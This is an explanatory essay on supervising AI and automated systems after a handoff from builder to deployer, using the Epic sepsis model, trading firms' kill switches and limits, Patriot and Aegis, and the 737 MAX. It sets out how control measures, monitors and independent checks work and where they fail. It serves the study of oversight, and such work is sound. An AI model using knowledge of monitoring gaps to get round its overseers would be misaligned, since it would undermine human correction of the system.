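# Who can supervise an AI system after its builders hand it off

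## What supervision requires and what a handoff changes

Supervising an AI system means watching it while it runs, noticing when it goes wrong, and correcting or stopping it. Some systems are supervised by employees of the company that built them. Many others are sold, licensed or downloaded, and then supervised by staff who took no part in the design. This transfer of responsibility for a running system from its builders to other people is called a handoff. It matters because much of the knowledge that helps people recognise faults stays with the builders unless someone passes it on. The new supervisors may not know what assumptions the system depends on, why its builders designed it as they did, or how it failed in testing.

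### A trading firm and a hospital ward

Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people, trades futures contracts with its own machine-learning system. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) draws on interviews, internal documents and three visits to study the firm. The system works out trading strategies from the data it receives. The firm's staff monitor the orders it places, and the engineers who know how it works are their colleagues. If the staff lose confidence in what is happening, they can use a kill switch, a function that immediately stops a system or cancels its pending actions.

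A nurse on an American hospital ward may work with a model from Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and medication among the model's inputs.

It uses these inputs to produce a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold raises an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of the model in August 2025. The people who designed the model work for another company, not on the ward.

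Both settings have the same four roles. The builder is the people or company that designed, trained and tested the system. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use under its own authority, whether or not it was also the builder. An operator runs the system from day to day. A supervisor is responsible for noticing when the system goes wrong and for correcting or stopping it. Sometimes the supervisor is also the operator. Tyler Capital is both builder and deployer, so its system is builder-run. On the ward, Epic is the builder and the hospital is the deployer. The nurse who answers an alert is an operator, and also a supervisor if the job includes judging whether the alert makes sense.

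The same hospital can have the builders of one model on its staff and no access to the builders of another. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of the US hospitals they surveyed used predictive AI in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% had models from their records vendor and 50% had models they had developed themselves.

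### Control and oversight

Supervision covers both control and oversight, terms people often use interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them mainly by timing and level. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures through measures such as programmed limits, required human approval and shutdown procedures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and works through detection, repair and incentives. Examples include an audit of past decisions and a board's review of whether the controls work.

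At Tyler Capital, the kill switch is a control, and a review after an incident is oversight. At the hospital, the alert threshold is a control that someone set in advance, while a study of how many sepsis cases the model missed last year is oversight. The distinction is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person watches in real time and steps in, and they concede that an inspector at the end of a production line could count as either part of the controlled system or an overseer of it. Their more important point for a handoff is that oversight meant to prevent harm needs a control to act through. A monitoring team that spots a fault but cannot intervene can only record it.

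Both kinds of supervision also depend on detecting failures. Manheim and Homewood note that reviewers miss failures either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding to recognise a given type of failure. Further review helps with the first problem but not the second. A deployer that adds a second reviewer with the same training as the first may therefore improve its supervision very little.

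### Four conditions for effective supervision

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that a person must meet for their supervision to reduce risk. The paper's use of "oversight" includes intervention while the system runs.

The first is causal power, which means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, which gives the person power only if it works. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that an admissions officer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

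The second, epistemic access, requires sufficient but not perfect knowledge of the situation. The supervisor has to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.

The third condition, self-control, means that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the supervisor must want to reduce the risk. A person with a conflicting interest, or no motivation to do the job properly, fails this condition even if they meet the other three.

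Effectiveness comes in degrees, so in practice the question is whether a supervisor is effective enough for the system at hand. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On that view, a deployer that names a supervisor without giving them the power or knowledge to act has not made them morally responsible for preventing harm.

### What the ward does not know

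A handoff mainly threatens the second condition, as Epic's sepsis model shows. According to Epic's own guidance, the model cannot produce accurate predictions in the first hour of a patient's evaluation unless a complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues found that 30% of the encounters that met the criteria for sepsis at the University of Michigan did so within that hour and without a blood count. At the other three health systems, the share ranged from 10% to 20%. Because the score itself doesn't show when it is unreliable, a nurse who doesn't know about this gap may be reassured by a low early score that an informed nurse would disregard.

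Design knowledge is knowledge of why a system is built as it is, what it assumes, and how it has failed before. The assumptions can be about people as well as data. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan relies on a passenger who can take the wheel. If a deployer starts using the car to transport children, the plan fails, although the car has not changed. Whoever approves the new use has to know about that assumption.

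The builders' knowledge is also limited. Tyler Capital's engineers did not write the strategies their system trades on, so they cannot explain every order by citing a rule that someone chose. A vendor's engineers may know little about the places where customers use their product. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The paper pooled outside tests of these models, measuring how reliably a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For version 1 of the sepsis model, Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The pooled result was 0.65, and results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

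So a supervisor needs to know both the system's design and the setting where it is used. The trading firm knows both. A handoff splits this knowledge between Epic, which knows the design, and the hospital, which knows its patients, laboratory and staff.

Hospitals can recover part of what they lack by testing the model on their own patients. Version 2 performed better than version 1 at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, but the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Supervisors can learn from such a test how often the model is wrong, but much less about why, or about what will happen when the ward changes its routines.

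Clinicians report the same difficulty with other tools. The systematic review *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI* found ten studies that raised concerns about clinicians' understanding of AI applications. One of those studies described users as having "no power to understand its mechanisms, or modify them". These reports describe experience and do not measure how well anyone supervised, but the quoted complaint covers both the first and second conditions.

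A handoff often weakens the first condition, power, though less uniformly. For a single patient, ward staff have plenty of power because they can ignore an alert or order tests without one. The hospital can change the alert threshold, silence repeat alerts, and have the model adjusted to its own historical records. It can also choose which version to run, and more than 100 organisations were still running the first one in August 2025. But the hospital depends on Epic to redesign the proprietary model. Switching the model off also has drawbacks. Hospitals relied on both versions for care, so Wong and colleagues could not run them silently side by side.

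Self-control and fitting intentions depend more on how an organisation arranges the job than on who built the system. For example, a tired engineer is no better placed to supervise than a tired nurse. A handoff may even improve the supervisor's intentions. Owners of a small trading firm have a strong reason to prevent losses because their own capital is at stake, but people who built a product and profit from it also have reasons to keep it running. An outside supervisor may find it easier to stop it.

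### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A handoff takes more than sending documents because some design knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down, and in some cases cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. In the standard example, a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. A formula gives how sharp the turn must be for a given speed and lean, but hardly any cyclist knows it, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Similarly, an engineer who has spent two years with a system may see that a log looks wrong before being able to say what is wrong with it. A patient interviewer could get some of this knowledge onto paper, but the rest passes from one person to another mostly through practice and working together,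 if it passes at all.

### Degrees of handoff

Some arrangements fall between a system that its builders run and one that anybody can download. They differ in who can see, change and stop the system. The last row covers a model's weights, the numbers set during training that a person needs to run a copy.

| Arrangement | Who sees its behaviour | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
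| Builder-run | The builder | The builder | The builder |
| Hosted by the builder, supervised by a customer | The customer, for its own use; the builder, as far as the contract allows | The builder; the customer can change only its own settings and instructions | The builder, for every customer; the customer, for its own use |
| Installed at the customer's site | The customer; the builder learns what the customer passes on | The customer, within technical and contractual limits; the builder, by supplying a new version | The customer |
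| Weights published for anyone to run | Whoever runs a copy | Whoever runs a copy, including by further training | Whoever runs a copy, for that copy only |

Real products do not always fit one row. Epic's sepsis model combines a design that the vendor controls with local adjustment and local thresholds.

The builder of a hosted model can stop it for every customer at once. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US government order, as Hale reported in *'Way out of line'* (2026). A customer's supervisor therefore has to plan for stops that someone else orders as well as those they might order themselves.

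Installing a model at the customer's site can leave the builder with less access to it than the customer has. In April 2026, during a legal dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic told an appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, and no kill switch, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). According to Newsday's account of the same filing, Anthropic also said it cannot manipulate its model Claude inside classified military networks. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the government had labelled it a security risk, but by August the government no longer disputed the lack of access. The company also pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Such testing gives a customer evidence of how a model behaves, but it is unclear how much it tells supervisors about why the model behaves that way.

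Builders are furthest removed from a running system when they publish its weights. Manheim and Homewood observe that developers of chatbots released this way generally have no oversight once others deploy them, and that users can get around the built-in controls by fine-tuning the model (training it further). They do not rule out publishing, but they expect a developer to justify it, for instance by showing that the foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits. A deployer may also download a copy that someone else has already fine-tuned. The original builder's documentation then describes a different model from the one the deployer's staff are monitoring.

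## Algorithmic trading: builders who watch their own systems

Many trading firms write their own algorithms and watch them from the same office, so trading is a good example of what supervision by a system's builders can do. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Professional trading without such programs is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. A fault can cost a firm a lot of money within minutes, and some of the industry's best-known failures happened at firms that had built their own systems.

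### Limits, alerts and the kill switch

Several people usually watch a trading algorithm. The trader in charge of it follows its orders, profit or loss, and positions (what the firm currently owns or owes). A risk team follows the same activity across the firm. Engineers look after the data feeds and network connections. Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, often look the next day for signs of market manipulation.

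None of them can approve orders one by one, because the trading is too fast. Min and Borch note that the fastest algorithms respond to a market change within microseconds (millionths of a second) or less. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a light, long enough for a program with a ten-microsecond response to react 25,000 times. People therefore do most of their supervising before trading starts, by setting limits, and after something has gone wrong, by stopping the system.

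The EU's detailed rules for these firms, known as RTS 6, have applied since January 2018 and list the limits a firm must set. A price collar blocks any order priced outside a set range. The firm must also cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends to an exchange. A throttle switches a strategy off after a set number of repeated runs, and the strategy stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

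ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader that an order is close to a limit, and the trader may dismiss the warning. A hard block stops the order, and ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trading desk can override it.

Trading limits work without anyone watching, but they only stop errors that exceed them. A cap on the size of each order won't stop a program that splits one large mistaken order into hundreds of small ones. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the running total as well as each order.

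During trading, RTS 6 requires an alert within five seconds of a suspicious event. Staff can then cancel an order, stop one algorithm, leave one market, or use the kill switch to cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders. The kill switch does not reverse completed trades, so the firm still holds whatever the algorithm has already bought.

Some practitioners doubt that watching in real time achieves much. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* draws on 2021 interviews with 19 people, mostly senior staff at investment firms, along with a few regulators. One manager described their firm's real-time tool, which detected only rapid increases in order activity, as "quite a crude surveillance tool". Another said their firm had deliberately slowed some algorithms to escape the more onerous requirements. The interviewees came from the researcher's own professional network,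 so their answers show what can happen at such firms but not how often.

### When Tyler Capital lost sight of its system

Min and Borch give the most detailed account of a builder-run firm handling an incident. They and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020. At Tyler Capital, the London firm that trades using machine learning, they held 23 formal interviews with 18 people and read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports.

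Tyler Capital's trading system ran on a server in Aurora, Illinois, next to the computers of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Staff in London monitored it through a network provider with two transatlantic cables. The provider had placed the cables far apart so that one accident would not disable both, but in February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor cut them both.

The system in Illinois went on trading normally, but London lost its fast view of the orders. The firm responded in this order:

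1. An automatic alert told staff that they had lost the monitoring link.
2. The head of trading took charge, following a procedure that the firm had written in advance.
3. He worked with the firm's infrastructure engineers, the network provider and the exchange to find the cause and judge the effect on the business.
4. He turned on a manual monitoring tool supplied by the exchange.
5. He decided that the tool, which was slightly slower than the lost link, was not good enough, and used the kill switch.

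The provider restored the service about twelve hours later. Staff then checked the whole system, reconciled every order and ran a backup network for another twelve hours. Afterwards they reviewed their response.

Trading firms routinely use the kill switch when losses become excessive, but Tyler Capital used it because staff could no longer watch the algorithm closely enough to know whether it was misbehaving. Nothing suggested that it was. The firm felt particularly exposed because the fault lay in an outside service that it did not control. A deployer of any AI system could also stop the system when staff can no longer monitor it closely enough, without knowing how it works inside.

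The head of trading led the response, not the machine-learning experts, which also matters for judging what the builders contributed. He needed to know what the cables carried, how much delay the firm could tolerate, and what the open orders might cost. This required knowledge of the operation more than of the model's design. The engineers helped establish the facts, and they were easy to reach because they worked for the same firm.

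Almost 30 minutes passed between the alert and the use of the kill switch. Min and Borch point out that this is slow compared with a system that acts in microseconds. They think most firms would have responded much faster to a fault in the trading itself, but they still conclude that human procedures need automatic controls to back them up.

Tyler Capital is probably close to a best case. Its managers let Min and Borch name the firm and had an interest in appearing careful. The researchers checked what people told them against documents, direct observation and other staff's accounts, and concluded that the commitment was real. They also judged that the firm had gone further than the others they met.

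Pausing a trading system can be sensible for one firm but do harm when many firms pause together. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US markets lost about $1 trillion in less than half an hour. The New York Stock Exchange's public data feed was running more than 20 seconds late for several stocks, while its faster private feeds were almost on time. Trading firms compare the two to check their data. When the feeds differed, many systems paused automatically, which removed buyers from a falling market. US regulators thought these pauses played no dominant part in the crash, but later researchers have disputed that.

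In the autumn of 2018 Tyler Capital, with the help of a US law firm, simulated a disaster much worse than the cable cut and then held mock litigation. In the scenario, several failures combined so that the system's strategies interacted, built up large positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was faulty. The lawyers then questioned Tyler Capital about its procedures as a regulator would.

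The law firm called the protections around the system "extremely strong", but Tyler Capital was paying for that opinion. The exercise led Tyler Capital to formalise and strengthen some of its monitoring procedures, which is better evidence that the exercise was useful. Being the builder helped Tyler Capital stage the scenario, because its engineers had to loosen some of the normal controls that would have prevented the disaster. A customer whose vendor controls those settings would need the vendor's help to stage the same test.

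### What EU rules expect supervisors to know

A firm that builds its own algorithms must still show that the people supervising them understand them. Four articles of RTS 6 deal with this most directly. The UK kept the rules after leaving the EU.

| Article | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Compliance staff | A general understanding of how the algorithms work; continuous contact with people who know them in technical detail; access to the kill switch, or constant contact with someone who has it |
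| 3 | Staff who manage the algorithms, and risk and compliance staff | Enough technical knowledge of the systems, the strategies, and how to monitor and test them; training and regular evaluation; for risk and compliance staff, the skill to follow up alerts and the authority to challenge traders |
| 4 | Firms that buy or outsource hardware or software | Full responsibility for meeting the rules, with enough knowledge and documentation to do so |
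| 16 | People who monitor trading in real time | Monitoring by the trader in charge and also by a risk function that does not report to the trader and can challenge them |

As a compromise, Article 2 does not require compliance staff to be programmers if they can talk to programmers. The weakness, one compliance professional said in the 2021 interviews, is that these staff then rely on "what they're told by the programmer". Another thought that very few people outside the trading desks and development teams could explain, even in basic terms, what each algorithm did. Several firms had tried keeping a register of algorithms in plain language, but readers still needed some technical knowledge to use it.

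The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, found similar differences among ten firms that trade with their own money. According to its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), all ten had adequate limits on orders, but their compliance teams varied much more. At some firms, compliance staff had strong technical knowledge and, before an algorithm went live, questioned developers about how it would behave. At others, they knew too little to challenge what the traders were doing.

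Some firms' self-assessments left out compliance training or outsourcing, although RTS 6 covers both. Some firms' inventories of algorithms did not list who was allowed to operate each one. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will make the necessary progress. Overall, the FCA thought self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018.

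Most of these ten firms ran algorithms they had developed themselves. Having the builders in-house did not by itself give every supervisor enough knowledge to do the job.

### Bought algorithms and algorithms that learn

Handoffs also happen within trading. Unregulated companies increasingly develop algorithms and sell them to regulated firms, according to the law firm CMS's commentary *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Buying can make sense for a smaller firm that cannot afford its own developers. One manager in the 2021 interviews argued that it is more efficient for a vendor to make one change for 100 clients than for each client to make it separately.

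A trading firm that buys an algorithm is fully legally responsible for it. ESMA expects the firm to understand how the algorithm works and to have access to data, testing documents and records. The contract should also let the firm suspend or end trading at any time without the vendor's consent, so that the vendor is never the only one who can stop the system. ESMA accepts that the firm may not directly control some technical requirements. The vendor can then promise in the contract to meet them, but the firm remains answerable if the vendor fails.

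A contract can make a firm responsible for an algorithm that the firm does not understand. Some firms in the FCA's 2025 review lacked a good technical understanding of how their bought-in algorithms had been developed. Firms with bought-in algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, while most of the others tested their own algorithms in their own environments. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* summarises an earlier study of Germany's 2013 law on high-frequency trading, which found that some small firms were openly breaking the law because they did not understand algorithms that other companies had developed.

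This is some of the better evidence that builders have an advantage, because it compares firms in one industry under similar rules. But it covers only knowledge and testing. Neither regulators nor researchers measured whether firms that bought their algorithms from outside had more incidents.

Machine learning reduces the advantage of having builders watch their own systems, because even they may be unable to explain a particular trade, as at Tyler Capital. ESMA says algorithms should be explainable and a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. Its briefing is a non-binding interpretation of EU trading rules, which do not specifically address AI.

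ESMA also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a substantial change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider retesting a system after retraining it. The builder has an advantage here because it knows when it last retrained the system and on what data, while a deployer will know only if the vendor tells it.

### Knight Capital and the cost of a slow response

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Dormant code in its own system started running and sent millions of mistaken orders. The firm could not recover from the loss, and a competitor soon bought it.

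Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a response as slow as Tyler Capital's in 2017 would have cost Knight about $307 million. An alert five seconds after the start, as RTS 6 now requires, would have sounded when the loss was still below $1 million. These figures only indicate the scale, because the loss may not have grown steadily and Tyler Capital was not facing a runaway algorithm. Still, they show that a prompt alert achieves little if people then spend half an hour working out what it means.

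Knight's own technical staff were there to respond. According to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, they tried to fix the problem by removing newly installed code from seven servers where it had been working properly. Removing it set off the old code on those servers as well, and the bad orders multiplied.

So the people closest to the system made the fault worse by trying to repair it before they stopped the system. Engineers may be especially prone to this, since their knowledge gives them plausible theories to test. An automatic limit on losses or repeated orders can stop the system before anyone knows the cause of the fault. Staff can do the same if the rule is to stop first and investigate afterwards, which is close to what Tyler Capital did.

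The Knight case also shows that a builder may not know everything its system contains, because a company can own code for years after its staff have stopped thinking about it.

### Two Sigma and the builder who could not be trusted

At Two Sigma, a US hedge fund with more than $60 billion under management, one of the builders allegedly caused the trouble. The firm kept its model code in a secure file that only its engineering team could update. It stored the models' parameters, numbers that help determine how a model behaves, in a separate database. Staff could change some of them without approval, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*.

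Employees noticed the weakness by March 2019, according to the SEC, but the firm did not address it until August 2023. Carlton Fields' *Builder of investment models deviates from blueprint* reports that some employees had warned senior management.

The SEC alleges that a developer used this access between November 2021 and August 2023 to secretly alter at least fourteen models that he had created or helped to create, according to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025). He allegedly did this to earn millions of dollars in extra pay. The criminal indictment, described in Foley's *Parallel SEC criminal actions have not gone away* (2025), alleges that when the firm discovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

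The changes cost some clients about $165 million, while others gained more than $400 million that the models should not have produced. Two Sigma repaid the losses and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The charges against the developer are allegations, but the firm's controls were weak even if those allegations are false.

If the allegations are true, the person who knew these models best was the wrong person to supervise them. He understood the system and had the power to act, but he did not meet the condition of fitting intentions. His knowledge would have helped him choose changes that colleagues were unlikely to notice. Monitoring for losses would have been a poor defence because many of the altered results looked like success.

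Requiring a second person's approval for every change to a live model would have made the scheme much harder. RTS 6 requires firms to record who made each material change to their trading software and who approved it. A rule that covers only code would repeat Two Sigma's mistake, since changing a parameter can alter a model's behaviour as much as rewriting a line of code.

### Firms that divide the knowledge on purpose

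Some trading firms prevent their own staff from understanding a whole system. *Organizational Ignorance* (Lange, 2016) draws on visits to five high-frequency trading firms, lasting from a few hours to six weeks, and on 82 interviews with traders and other industry professionals. The firms feared that an employee would leave with a profitable strategy. The fastest strategies are easy to copy because their code is short and simple.

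Many of the fastest firms therefore used what one lawyer called a vertical model. A trader devised a strategy and passed parts of it to developers, who might work for several traders and saw only fragments of each strategy. One trader compared the work to doing a jigsaw without the picture. A separate risk and capital team set price and loss limits and caught typing errors. A partner at a company that ran the technology for such firms said that sometimes even "the head of trading doesn't know what that algo is doing".

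In the alternative, horizontal model, everyone on a team can see everything from the first formula to the final order. Firms used it mainly for complicated strategies that a rival would struggle to reproduce. Interviewees recognised that the vertical model prevented colleagues from learning from one another and the firm from accumulating knowledge. Some firms tried to reduce these problems by showing people more of the code the longer they stayed.

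Some of the ignorance Lange encountered may have been feigned. One trader turned off the screen showing his code before letting her watch him trade, but after his colleagues had gone home, he explained in great detail how he had built his system. The fieldwork also predates RTS 6, which now requires firms to employ enough people with technical knowledge of their algorithms. But firms did use passwords and divide their teams, and they still have the same reasons to do so.

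Such a firm builds its own system, but there may be no one person there who knows everything a builder would be expected to know. A supervisor can therefore have the same gap in knowledge as someone who bought the system from a vendor, even when the developers sit a few desks away. A vendor's support engineer may not understand the whole product either, so it is safer for a deployer to ask which people do and whether they will be available during an incident.

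### The case for an independent check

An independent check means supervision by someone who does not answer to the builder or operator and may challenge them. Article 16 of RTS 6 requires one even when the trader in charge is fully competent. Under ESMA's strict reading, the monitors must not report to the trader or take part in the trader's work, and they need the powers, tools and procedures to challenge what the trader does. The head of a trading desk does not qualify, and neither does an IT department, because ESMA does not regard it as having the means to challenge a trader. By that standard, the head of trading who stopped Tyler Capital's system in 2017 could not have served as the firm's independent check.

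US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for a similar idea. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models, described it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get the model changed. It said they need the right incentives, enough competence, and enough influence to get flaws fixed.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists "effective independent challenge" among its main elements, along with oversight of outside vendors. (The FDIC, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, is one of the three regulators that issued it.)

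The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, as the FDIC said in a release quoted in regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Regulators can still criticise a bank if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026). The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, but it covers other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes. A bank that wants an independent check on a chatbot or an AI agent therefore has to work out its own approach or borrow one from the guidance for simpler models.

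The main objection to independent supervisors is that they know less than the people they check. One interviewee in the 2021 study said trading staff "would pull the wool over the eyes of compliance people". An independent monitor who must accept the developers' account of every alert adds little protection.

Firms have found ways to narrow the gap. One compliance professional recruited monitors from the trading and programming floors, believing that people who have done the work are best at watching it. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) praised firms that had a separate team check code quality. Both methods take skilled people away from work that earns money, which is harder for small firms to afford.

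Some independent checks need much less expertise. The risk teams that Lange describes could cap a strategy's losses without knowing how it made its profits. A second person can refuse to approve an unexplained change to a model, and a monitor can stop trading when the data feed fails. These measures would have addressed much of what went wrong at Knight and Two Sigma. A deployer can arrange them for a system it did not build if it controls the system's settings and can stop it.

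Builders add the ability to find out why a system failed, change it, and judge whether the repair worked. This ability matters most after a system has been stopped. Tyler Capital needed one decision to halt its system, but its staff had to check the whole system and account for every order before the firm was satisfied that normal trading was safe. A deployer with a working kill switch can stop a system it bought on its own authority, but it may need the builder's help to restart the system safely.

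## What has gone wrong when operators did not know the design

At Knight Capital, the staff who mishandled the fault worked for the firm that owned the code. But soldiers, pilots, nurses and scientists often supervise systems that other people designed, and several of their failures have led to long investigations. The findings help us work out what the builders knew that the operators did not, and whether anyone could have written it down. We cannot use them to estimate how often such failures happen, because investigators mostly study cases that went badly.

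### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three airmen aboard.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of the crews' side. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied the shootdowns for the Army. He had a stake in the story because he had warned against the way the Army was using the system.

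The crews knew their procedures from drills, and the Army expected them to trust the system without question. They were much less prepared to judge when the automatic mode might be wrong. An engineer at a main contractor had once told Hawley that the mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's users could tolerate a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where friendly aircraft also fly. Its logic could not reliably handle ambiguous radar tracks, and the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence a decision.

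People had written about much of this before the 2003 shootdowns. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each engagement. The Army came out of the war very confident in automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper about the dangers and urged caution to the people who developed the system and its training, without success. After the shootdowns, a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

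So the deployer already had the warning in its own organisation. The crews needed someone with authority to turn it into training and rules.

The F-18 shootdown depended on a much smaller piece of knowledge, that in automatic mode an order to ready the launchers was equivalent to an order to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." A battery launched an interceptor, which searched for the nonexistent missile and homed in on the F-18.

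A checklist could have stated in one line what that order would do. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. If he forgot, he needed practice more than another document.

Other factors contributed to both losses. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the Tornado (2004) found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot battery did not have all its communications equipment. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

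Hawley also blames personnel policy. After 1991 the Army shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people, and routine reassignments moved soldiers before they became proficient. After the shootdowns, the Army changed the chain of command and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. As of 2017, similar errors still occurred in operational tests when events departed from the script, so teaching crews that the system can be wrong was evidently not enough to make them good at catching its mistakes.

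### Aegis crews and the rules they write

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against similar threats, but its crews have more say over the automation. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews help write "doctrine statements", rules for how the system treats an object it detects, based on features such as speed, altitude and direction. A crew can let Aegis fire automatically at one kind of threat and require a person's approval for another. Crews test the rules before relying on them.

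When Aegis acts on one of these rules, someone aboard is likely to know why the rule is there, though the system's engineers still know far more about its software than any crew does. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, so its crews had fewer configuration choices to make and learn from. The contrast suggests that a deployer can give operators some design knowledge by involving them in configuration. The comparison is imperfect because Navy and Army crews also differ in training, experience and working conditions.

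On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used the Aegis combat system, shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed that an Iranian fighter was descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, and that crew members under stress had misread or misreported the information. The captain authorised the launch, so the system did not fire automatically.

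The investigators also recommended changes to the displays, which did not make it easy to see whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A crew that understands its own firing rules can still misjudge the situation, especially if the display makes the mistake easy. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents.

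### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

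Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, incorrect data from one sensor indicated that the nose was much too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The Lion Air pilots had no explanation of MCAS in their manual or training. They knew how to fly earlier versions of the 737, and they had a checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves when it should not. Boeing knew a good deal more, according to *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the US House transportation committee:

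- MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.
- Boeing had expanded it to work at low speeds, with about four times its original power to move the stabiliser.
- Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its own test pilots had needed more than ten and found the result catastrophic.

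Boeing argued that MCAS could be left out of the manual because pilots needed to recognise the symptom of a fault, and knowing the name of the software behind it would not help them. Under the runaway-stabiliser checklist, pilots switch off the electric trim motor and move the stabiliser by hand, whatever caused the fault.

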